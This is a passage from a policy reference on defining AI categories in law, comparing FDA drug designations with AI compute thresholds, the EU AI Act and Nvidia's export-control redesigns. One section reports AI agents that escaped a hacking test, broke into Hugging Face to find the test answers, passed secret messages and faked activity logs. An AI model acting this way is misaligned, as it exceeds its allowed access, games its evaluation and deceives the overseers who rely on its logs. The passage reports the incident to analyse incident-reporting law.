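The FDA awarded 22 vouchers and has approved 12 of the drugs. The vouchers were valuable to companies, because several of these approvals came at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. The programme also attracted suspicions of favouritism towards companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering their prices. These suspicions are almost impossible to settle because affordability is one of the criteria, and a company that cut its price would have met that criterion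 whether it did so to please the president or to help patients.

*FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reports that experts repeatedly questioned how the FDA chose voucher winners. Drug companies also wanted clearer procedures, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*. Even firms that might benefit from discretion have trouble planning around it. After an executive order on psychedelic drugs in April 2026, the FDA gave vouchers to three companies developing psilocybin or methylone for psychiatric conditions. A month later the commissioner left and the awards stopped. Companies can still apply, but a Reuters source said their applications make no progress.

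Breakthrough status has been more durable because Congress wrote its test into law, and a new commissioner can't stop applying it. The statute also requires clinical evidence, so a critic can at least ask what evidence an official relied on. For the priority voucher, a critic would first have to find out which of five very different standards the official used.

### What judgment costs

Congress gave the FDA no extra money for the breakthrough programme in 2012. In the first two years, the senior council held 51 face-to-face discussions covering 72 requests and reviewed another 92 by email, while the drug centre had more than 600 vacancies. The FDA now has over 1,000 open jobs, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). An agency that judged AI models by their capabilities would also need scarce experts.

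Companies have little reason to hold back weak requests, which officials must then judge. John Jenkins, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the 2015 Brookings meeting that applicants had nothing to lose, because the FDA charged no fee and kept denials confidential. Chandra and colleagues estimate that breakthrough status could save a company more than $5 million in phase 3 costs alone. At $5 million, a request with a 5% chance of success is worth $250,000, so applying is worthwhile if preparing the request costs less than that.

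George Demetri, an oncologist at the meeting, suggested that a sizable fee and public disclosure of requests and decisions would make companies more careful. A $300,000 fee would be more than the request with a 5% chance of success is worth. A small company with the average 19% chance would still expect to gain, since its request is worth $950,000, but it might not have the cash, so the companies that benefit most from the FDA's advice could be the first to stop asking for it. The fee would have to be higher to deter a large company, which gains from earlier sales as well as cheaper trials.

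Publishing denials would take the FDA almost no effort and would let outsiders check whether it treats similar drugs alike. It would also hurt some companies that apply early with good drugs. Investors might have taken brigatinib's first denial as a sign that the drug was poor, when the FDA only wanted data from more patients. Several FDA officials preferred that companies talk to the reviewers before applying, and a representative of Ariad, brigatinib's developer, agreed that this would have helped. An informal conversation takes less staff time than a full review that ends in a denial.

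## Does the drug record carry over to AI?

A drug company has to approach the FDA to get a special status. An AI developer that would rather not be regulated has no reason to approach anyone, so a definition that worked for drugs may not work for AI. The case for borrowing from the drug record is an argument in five steps:

1. Companies change their products or claims to fit a category when the status is worth enough.
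2. The drug definitions that held up did so because of their design.
3. AI developers have similar incentives.
4. AI regulators can observe similar facts.
5. AI definitions should therefore copy the design features that worked for drugs.

If any of the first four statements is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Most published comparisons between the FDA and AI ask a broader question, which is whether governments should approve AI models before companies release them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) reports that 43 submissions to a US government consultation on AI mentioned the FDA as an inspiration. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and reviewed earlier studies, concentrating on how the FDA regulates the riskiest medical devices and software. It credits the FDA's record to five features working together:

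- closer scrutiny of riskier and newer products
- contact with the developer throughout development
- wide access to the company's information
- a burden of proof on the developer
- a balance between safety and innovation

*Safe before Sale* recommends that regulators approve foundation models before release, but acknowledges that its sample was small and that many of its interviewees may strongly support the FDA's approach. Co-author Merlin Stein told Hendrix (2023), in *An FDA for AI?*, that governments can't apply the FDA model "one-to-one".

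*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed approval scheme for AI, based mainly on US aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before a large training run and again before release. The paper grades the obstacles to such a scheme by seriousness. For many of them, it says that whether they would defeat the scheme "is an empirical question", a phrase it borrows from Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a book on the FDA, and his co-author Ezell.

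### Do companies change their claims when it pays?

Drug companies do game fast-track categories, though less often than critics suggest. Some requested orphan status for a patient group defined only by the entry criteria of their own trial, but drugs for subsets of patients defined by a biomarker made up only a small share of new orphan drugs.

A definition has to hold up even if only a few companies try to game it, so this evidence is enough to justify careful drafting. It is weaker support for rules that would impose heavy costs on every AI developer.

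### The wording or the FDA's power

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which grew out of a meeting of specialists in drug regulation and AI, attributes the FDA's influence mainly to its control over which drugs reach the market. A company that withholds evidence can't sell its drug. Companies also have a reason to cooperate because they will probably need the agency's approval for their next drug. Doctors and insurers can act as a further check by refusing to prescribe or pay for a drug they think doesn't help.

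Unlike drug companies, AI developers do not need official approval to release a model under any of the AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. If the drug definitions held only because companies feared for their approvals, copying the wording into an AI law would achieve little.

The drug record offers a partial test, because some of the FDA's categories failed even though it had full power to refuse sale. Companies could use an orphan designation to avoid studies in children until the FDA changed the rule, and the courts read "same disease or condition" more broadly than the agency wanted.

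The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a similar failure with medical devices. A device can take a faster route to market if it resembles one the FDA has already cleared. The new device can then serve as the comparison for the next one. Reviews of this route have found "predicate creep", in which devices drift away from the originally approved use over several generations. The similarity test allowed this drift even though the FDA controlled entry to the market at every step.

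The power to keep a product off the market therefore can't make up for a poor definition. Orphan status gives some reason to think that a good definition can work without that power. A company submits its patient figures to get the tax credit and the exclusivity, and the FDA can refuse both without keeping the drug off the market. The agency gets the evidence because it can withhold these benefits, but most of the AI laws give officials nothing comparable to withhold.

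*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would give the US government the power to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

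This would give officials leverage, but it would also give firms much more reason to stay just outside the definition. Orphan status similarly became more attractive when Congress added benefits without changing the test for qualifying.

### A developer that wants out files nothing

A company has to request orphan status, so an official can examine the request before the company gains anything. A developer that decides its model is below 10^26 operations sends nothing to the state. An official therefore cannot distinguish between a developer that trained a small model, one that stopped just short of the threshold to avoid the law, and one that crossed the threshold and kept quiet. Only the last has broken the law. The FDA could count weak requests for orphan subsets because companies had to submit them, but no state agency could produce such a count for AI.

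The decision rule for gaming, q·V > c + p·F, also changes. A developer that classifies itself doesn't need an official to agree, so q, the chance of success, is close to 1. With no penalty for staying within the wording, the rule becomes

V > c

Gaming pays whenever the duties would cost more than the change needed to avoid them.

The American state laws mainly require disclosure and reporting, so for most leading developers the cost of altering a model to escape them (c) is probably far larger than the benefit (V). *Certified Safe* put the cost of training a leading model in 2024 at around $100 million, and a company is unlikely to weaken such a model to save on paperwork.

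A developer that plans to go just over the threshold may gain by stopping below it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the duties cost $3 million. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations might lose $1 million in sales by stopping at 0.99 × 10^26, so it would come out $2 million ahead. One that planned to use 3 × 10^26 might lose $200 million by stopping there, far more than the duties would cost it. Heavier duties would give developers further above the threshold a reason to stop below it.

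The difference between drugs and AI is only partial, because drug companies sometimes want to escape a duty too. Companies used the children's designation to avoid paediatric studies, but they had to request it, so the FDA knew which drugs were involved. AI developers also sometimes want to be inside a category, when it brings an exemption or faster treatment. The manoeuvres in this table are invented.

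| Status a developer might want | How it might fit the wording | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's exclusion for models still in research or development | Describe a finished model as a prototype while staff use it every day | The developer, at first |
| The EU's exemptions for some open-source models | Publish the model under a licence that is open in name only | The developer, at first |
| The lighter duties for smaller firms in the American state laws | Move revenue to another company, although California counts affiliates together | The developer |
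| A faster review for beneficial AI, which the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests considering | Present a general model as a tool for scientific discovery | A regulator |

The drug record applies most directly to a faster review for AI because, as with drugs, a developer would have to apply and an official would have to judge the evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests streamlined procedures for "demonstrably beneficial" AI. That is about as vague as the "substantial improvement" test for breakthrough status, which at least requires early results from patients. A faster review with no minimum standard of evidence would probably attract even more weak applications than the breakthrough programme does.

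For the other three statuses, the developer can usually act on its own reading of the law. Its motive resembles a drug company's, but an official may never see its claim.

### What a regulator can observe

Training compute is usually harder for outsiders to check than a patient count, which they can compare with published studies of the disease. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says that compute can be readily measured and verified, and that a developer can estimate it before training starts. This is true for someone who has the developer's records, but outsiders usually have no similar published source to check the developer's figure against.

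*Certified Safe* considers secret large-scale training a fairly minor problem because few data centres can do it, the equipment is very expensive, and a 2023 executive order required large computing clusters to report their location and capacity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the order has since been rescinded. Even with such reports, an official would learn only that a company could have trained a very large model, not whether a particular run ended at 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26.

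Another difference, according to the AI Now Institute, is that many AI systems are not fixed objects the way drugs are. A tablet on sale today contains the molecule that the FDA approved, but a developer can retrain a model a week after releasing it, and other companies can copy it or combine it with another. The law therefore also has to settle when two models count as the same.

This objection is sound, but drug categories also depend on facts that change, such as the number of people with Covid-19. The FDA already regulates products that change. Developers of medical software can give the agency a plan listing the changes they expect to make. Once the FDA accepts the plan, they can make those changes without a new approval, though a new use still needs one. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends a similar arrangement for foundation models, with extra checks for any substantial change outside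 the plan.

Such a plan works only if the developer can foresee the changes, and developers can't always predict what a new version of a general-purpose model will be able to do. Companies may also leave changes out. The institute notes that aviation firms have under-reported changes to avoid costs such as retraining.

Deciding what to test is also harder for AI. A drug company claims that its drug treats a particular disease, and agrees with the FDA before a trial on which results will count as success. The AI Now Institute observes that makers of general-purpose AI are much less likely to make specific, testable claims. The orphan subset rule depends on such a claim, because an official asks whether the drug would be unsuitable for other patients with the same disease. Officials have no similar question to ask about a model with no stated use.

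The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications, such as diagnostic tools, better than the general models they are built on. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants review at both levels. It argues that by the time a company builds an application, a dangerous feature of the underlying model may already have spread to many products.

Both arguments have merit, and together they explain much of the appeal of training compute as a legal test. A law that covers general models before anyone has chosen a use for them needs a test that doesn't depend on the use, and a count of training operations is one of the few available.

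Officials also can't be sure that the product they test is the one customers get. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. *Certified Safe* describes a comparable trick, in which a developer deploys a different model from the one officials approved, and lists it among the most serious obstacles to its own scheme. It suggests that regulators repeat a random or secret selection of the company's tests. This could expose false results but wouldn't reveal a model that the developer substituted afterwards.

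### What to keep and what to change

Three features of the better drug definitions survive these objections, two of them with adjustments.

| Feature | Drug example | Use in an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| The test depends on the product, whatever the company calls it | The orphan subset rule | A model's marketing label should make no difference to its status |
| The law states the least evidence that can be enough | Breakthrough status | Suitable for exemptions and faster reviews, where a developer asks for something |
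| Officials check again before the main benefit begins | Orphan status in the EU | Officials would have to check after major changes too, because models change after release |

Legislators writing AI laws should not copy the permanence of the orphan-drug limit, which became worse at identifying unprofitable drugs as prices rose. Stein told Hendrix that *Safe before sale* avoided the term "frontier AI" because the frontier constantly moves. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to allow changes to both a threshold's value and what it measures.

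A legislature can create an equivalent of the drug application by requiring developers to file even if they say they are outside the category. This would need a second, lower threshold. For example, a law that regulates models above 10^26 operations could require a short notice for any training run above 2 × 10^25. A developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 would then have to file a notice, so officials could see how many runs ended just below the main threshold. A developer could also stop just below the lower threshold, but its model would have used less than a fifth of the compute that triggers the main duties.

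The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends compulsory advance notice of large training runs, modelled on the early submissions that device makers send to the FDA. The EU already requires notice for models above its threshold. Officials would still need a way to verify the notices.

A drug company has to show that its drug qualifies for a status. For an AI category that imposes duties, the equivalent is to make a developer show that it does not qualify. Connor Dunlop, who co-wrote *Safe before sale*, told Hendrix that AI rules often leave the burden with the regulator. His example was Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had an agreement for early access to models but had to find any risks itself.

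SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have left part of the definition to the developer. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the bill would have covered a newly trained model only if the training compute cost more than $100 million "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The EU's rebuttable presumption is closer to the approach used for drugs, because a developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to persuade the Commission that the model is an exception.

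Drug companies complained that the orphan subset rule made them prove a negative, and AI developers could make the same complaint with more justification, because no developer can prove that its model will never help anyone build a weapon. Developers can show how many operations they used, which existing models they started from and who has access to the result, because they control the records. A law could put the burden of proof on developers for those facts and leave officials to judge how dangerous the model is.

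This is a lighter burden than the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal, which would require developers to prove that their models are safe before release. It is enough for a definition, which only has to settle which developers must do the safety work. It would also favour large companies less. The institute warns that the cost of FDA-style approval could limit the number of developers, but a short notice with supporting records would cost very little compared with the training run.

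## The frontier model: drawing a line by training compute

A law can require developers to prove how much compute they used in training, and California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Like the 200,000-patient limit for orphan drugs, this is a bright-line test, which can give a clear answer and still cover the wrong products.

### The case for a compute line

A legislature that wants to regulate the most powerful models has to define who is covered before anyone knows what those models can do. A developer plans a large training run months ahead and has to reserve the chips, so it knows beforehand roughly how many operations the run will use. A compute threshold therefore lets officials ask for a safety plan while there is still time to act on it. Tests of the finished model's abilities come later and can miss an ability nobody thought to look for.

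A compute line also takes little expertise to apply. The FDA needs senior doctors to decide whether a drug is a "substantial improvement", but an engineer with the training records can add up a model's training operations. The total is the same whether the developer sells the model as a coding tool or as a general assistant.

The line should also be hard to evade. A drug company can rename a group of patients at almost no cost, while a developer that cuts its training compute usually gets a worse model. This depends on a close link between compute and capability, which existed when the EU drafted its AI Act. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text, then made up 90% to 99% of training compute. More pre-training compute consistently produced more capable models.

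*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for a modest use of compute thresholds. A model that crosses the threshold should trigger a notice to the regulator and closer scrutiny, such as tests and risk assessments, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. The paper also recommends that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

A compute line used as a first filter should miss few dangerous models, because a model below the line never reaches the later tests. False alarms matter less, because those tests will clear a harmless model.

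### From an executive order to three state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly.

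President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then other rules had borrowed its larger number, 10^26. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used it, as did the AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule that the Trump administration later dropped. In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed SB 53, which imposes lighter duties but keeps the same threshold, and New York and Illinois followed California.

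The compute threshold remained through all these steps, but the power to revise it quickly was lost. California's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the act covered. Amendments replaced that power with an annual report containing recommendations, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and dropped the separate threshold for biological models, which was meant to cover smaller models that could be dangerous if trained on the right data.

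### Capable models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed information about its models' training compute, which AI companies usually keep secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

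Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that some of the models had used far fewer than 10^26 FLOPs, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that the count includes the later stages of training. SB 53 counts those stages too, so Anthropic had not got below the line by leaving them out.

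In 2025, lawyers and forecasters mostly expected the opposite problem. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of "scope creep" as cheaper computing and continued investment pushed more models over the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 training operations by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25.

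Anthropic's disclosure does not refute that forecast, which covers every developer and runs for two more years. But such forecasts start from estimates of existing models' training compute. If those estimates are also too high for other companies, fewer models will cross the line than expected.

The estimates are fragile because outsiders have to guess most of the inputs. In the LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov explains that he had estimated Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, partly by working backwards from what they cost to run. After the disclosure, he changed several assumptions, including the number of parameters a model uses for each token. Under the rule of thumb from the background section, 6 × parameters × tokens, doubling that number doubles the estimate for a given number of training tokens.

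| | Parameters used per token | Training tokens per parameter | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Nesov's revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Both sets of assumptions looked reasonable to an informed outsider, and they put the same models on opposite sides of the legal line.

Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. If either was, Anthropic is a frontier developer under the state laws and must meet the duties that apply to the company as a whole. But a Claude model below that threshold would still not be a frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when releasing it.

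The line can also include weak models and miss stronger ones. A mediocre model trained wastefully with 2 × 10^26 operations is inside the category, while a better model trained efficiently with 8 × 10^25 is outside it. California's legislature said it wanted to reach the "very most advanced" systems, but some of the most advanced models in 2026 fell below its line.

### What efficiency does to a fixed number

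*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models that have taken different tests by putting the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty on a single scale. Using that scale, it estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability a year later.

If a capability costs C₀ operations today, its cost after t years is

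C(t) = C₀ ÷ 6^t

For example, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train uses just enough compute to count as a frontier model. The table also shows a slower, threefold rate because estimates of this kind are uncertain.

| | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Compute needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| After one year | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
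| After two years | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

At the sixfold rate, the training compute needed for the capability falls below the American line after about five weeks and below the EU's 10^25 line after about 17 months. Even at the slower rate, it is well below the American line within a year.

How serious this is depends on what the category is for. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, an older capability can safely drop out, provided that the newest models stay above the line. If it is meant to prevent catastrophes, it fails when a dangerous capability drops out. A model able to help someone build a weapon is as dangerous in its second year as in its first, and by then more developers can afford to make one. California's law has both aims. The arithmetic alone shows that a fixed line will fail to prevent catastrophes, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that it has also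 begun to fail to cover the most advanced models.

The calculation assumes that the average gain applies to the capabilities that matter for safety. Ho and colleagues measure progress by benchmark scores, and the compute needed for a skill such as planning a cyberattack could fall faster or more slowly than the average.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the points above because a company's research depends on its whole stock of chips, used for thousands of experiments as well as for training the models it sells, while the state laws count only the operations that go into one model. Epoch AI points out that many of the methods behind recent gains, such as having one model write training data for another, use a lot of compute that legal definitions often leave out.

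### Drift, or gaming?

Anthropic could easily have afforded bigger training runs. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). A run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours at the chip speed used in the background section. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $83 million, less than 1% of the quarter's spending. A suspicious reader might therefore wonder whether the company kept its models small to escape the law.

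The evidence suggests that Anthropic wasn't limiting training compute to escape the law. A developer trying to do that would stop just below the line, because using less compute makes a model less capable. Anthropic says that many of its models used considerably less than 10^26 operations. It has also asked for a lower line, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The state laws impose only light duties, so it had little to gain by avoiding them. A simpler explanation is that smaller models cost less to run for millions of customers.

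By the test given earlier in this reference, this is drift, because the models would probably have had the same compute if the legal line had been at 8 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26, or if there had been no law. Anthropic has an interest in appearing more efficient than its rivals, as McCandlish says he believes it is. Outsiders also cannot rule out that one run ended early for legal reasons, but that would not explain the compute of a whole year of models.

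As with the old drugs that earned vouchers, only changing the definition will help. Larger fines or more audits would make no difference.

Drift also makes gaming easier. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations once had to accept a weaker model to get below the line. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the developer can instead wait five weeks and reach the same capability with 10^26 operations. The burden of the change, c in the decision rule V > c, has shrunk to a short delay.

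### How Nvidia designed chips around a number

American export controls on AI chips led one company to design a product that fit just under a numerical limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. That chip had more than three times the processing power named in the rule, but Nvidia could still sell it without a licence because it exchanged data too slowly to meet the other condition.

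| US action | What it restricted | What Nvidia sold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Processing power of 4,800, combined with data exchange at 600 gigabytes per second | The A800 and H800, with slower data exchange |
| October 2023 rule | Processing power of 4,800 by itself, with a lower limit of 2,400 for many chips | The H20, at about 2,370 |
| April 2025 notice to Nvidia | The H20, and any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speed | Nothing without a licence; the government began granting licences that August |

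The 2023 rule dropped the data-exchange condition and added a limit on processing power per unit of chip area, to stop companies from dividing one powerful chip into several weaker ones. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day". The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025.

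Nvidia broke no rule with any of these chips, but the A800 and H800 were gaming in the sense used here. The controls were meant to deny China the means to train advanced AI, and slower connections between the chips made training somewhat less efficient without preventing it.

The H20 is a harder case. It had only about 15% of the H100's processing power, so the new limit had removed most of what makes a chip good for training. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps when a company runs a finished model for its users. The rule measured a chip's usefulness for training, and Nvidia built a chip that was good for running models instead.

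Nvidia's incentive to study the chip rules was much stronger than any incentive the state AI laws create. When the government restricted the H20, Nvidia said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. If an AI law imposed costs on that scale, developers would have reason to study its definition of compute just as closely. They would look first at what the count leaves out, such as the compute used for a larger model whose outputs train a smaller one.

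The first chip rule also shows the danger of joining two conditions with "and", since a product that misses either one falls outside the rule. A legislature that adds a second condition to a compute threshold, perhaps to spare small firms, gives every developer another way to avoid the law.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released.

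California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But Jonathan Snow, an official at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

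"Threshold" could refer to either of two tests here. OpenAI had to report the event only if its models were frontier models, which depends on compute, and the event was a critical safety incident, which has a separate definition. McCandlish blamed the compute threshold for leaving the incident outside the rules. But he also said that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use, so it is unclear how he could tell that OpenAI's models were below 10^26.

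Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find enough in the definition of an incident to explain the result, without mentioning the compute line at all. The definition, which is the same in all three states, has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused nothing of the kind. The fourth category requires no injury, but it has several conditions, and an event must meet them all:

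- **The model used deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.** In July this was uncertain. The evaluation group METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, so the condition now looks easier to meet.
- **It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.** KQED reports that the law excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and not deception.
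- **The behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and was a long way from the mass casualties described in the statute.

The last condition is circular. The state wants reports so that it can judge whether an incident reveals a serious risk, but a developer has to report only if the incident has already revealed one. The developer also makes that judgment itself.

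To separate the two causes, one can change each part of the law in turn.

| Change to California's law | Would OpenAI have had to report? |
|---|---|
| Lower the compute line to 10^25 and keep the definition of an incident | Probably not, since the attack would still fail the last condition |
| Keep the line at 10^26 and make any break-in to another company's systems reportable | Yes, if at least one of the models had used more than 10^26 operations |
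| Make both changes | Almost certainly |

Judging by the public evidence, the definition of an incident was therefore the main cause. The compute threshold may have been a second, independent cause, but nobody can confirm that without OpenAI's training records. Mission Local reports that later disclosures of similar break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta did not fall under SB 53 either.

State officials seem to have reached a similar view of the incident rules. Newsom ordered a review in September, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) later announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature adopted those standards, less would depend on where the compute line falls.

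The attack was reportable in Europe, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), and OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about it. Under the Act, providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, which include serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. There is no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The Act's accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable. The EU's compute line is also ten times lower, so there was much less doubt about whether the models were covered.

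Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable. An attack by unreleased models alone would be a harder case because the Act excludes research and development. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover a model that a company never releases. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts are unsure how far the EU's powers reach when a model escapes from a test. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that even after a developer files a report, the EU does not require an independent investigation.

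### Who can move the line

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new act of the European Parliament by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The AI Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold, such as a capable model that used 8 × 10^24 operations.

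California's officials have neither power, and only a new statute can change the definitions. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* sets the criteria for the Department of Technology's yearly review, and these also favour keeping a compute threshold. A capability test would be harder to apply, and a developer could not know the result before training begins.

The delay is significant at the current pace of progress. California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, unless they have an urgency clause, backed by two-thirds of the legislature, or use some other special route (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If the department recommended a new line by its deadline of 1 January 2027 and the legislature passed it that year, it would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, a capability that required 10^25 operations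 at the time of the report would require about 1.7 × 10^24.

Lowering the line tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25, offsets only about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate, or about 25 months at the threefold rate. The department would therefore do better to recommend a line that fits the models at the time the law takes effect, rather than those at the time it writes its report.

The legislature could also write into the statute a line that falls by a set factor every January. Developers could plan ahead, and the legislature would not have to pass a new law each year. But a line that started at 10^25 and fell sixfold a year would reach 2.8 × 10^23 after two years, close to the 10^23 at which the EU's guidance begins to treat a model as general-purpose. It would then cover many ordinary models along with the dangerous ones, and if algorithmic progress slowed, there would be no good reason to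 lower it that far.

Kumar and Manning consider a line that moves with the largest training run so far and covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, whereas the number above any fixed line keeps growing. It would probably have covered many of the Claude models that fell below 10^26. But to apply it, a developer would have to know how much compute the largest run in the world used, and AI companies normally keep those figures secret from one another.

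## General-purpose models and models made from other models

The law has to define which models are general enough to regulate and what counts as a single model before anyone adds up a model's training operations. A developer could exploit either definition, by presenting a broad model as a narrow one or by splitting training across several models that each look small.

### The European test of generality

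The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can competently perform, but doesn't list the tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concluded that a precise list was not feasible and that developers needed a criterion that was simple to check. Its "indicative criterion", given in the background section, is that a model was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

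The number comes from a passage in the Act's preamble under which models count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. The Commission calculated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size. One had 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × (6 × 10^8) × (3.6 × 10^13), or about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. The totals for the eight models ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

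An earlier working paper had proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it to 10^23 after deciding that several of its first examples were unrepresentative, because academic and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the threshold in July 2026.

At the chip speed and price assumed in the previous section, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $83,000, so the category is wide. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be. Even with a threshold this low, outsiders were unsure about more than a third of the candidates.

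The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". A model that meets it falls outside the category if it can do only a few things, and a broadly capable model belongs to the category even if its training took fewer than 10^23 operations. The first five cases in this table come from the Commission, and the last is invented.

| Model | Does it meet the criterion? | Is it general-purpose? |
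|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech, 10^24 operations | Yes, because it generates text | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Plays chess or video games, 10^24 | No, because it generates no language, images or video from text | No, if it can only play games |
| Makes songs from written lyrics, 10^24 | Yes, because singing counts as speech | No, if it can only make music |
| Generates text but handles few tasks well, 10^22 | No, because it used too little compute | No |
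| Generates text after training on a broad range of internet text, 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
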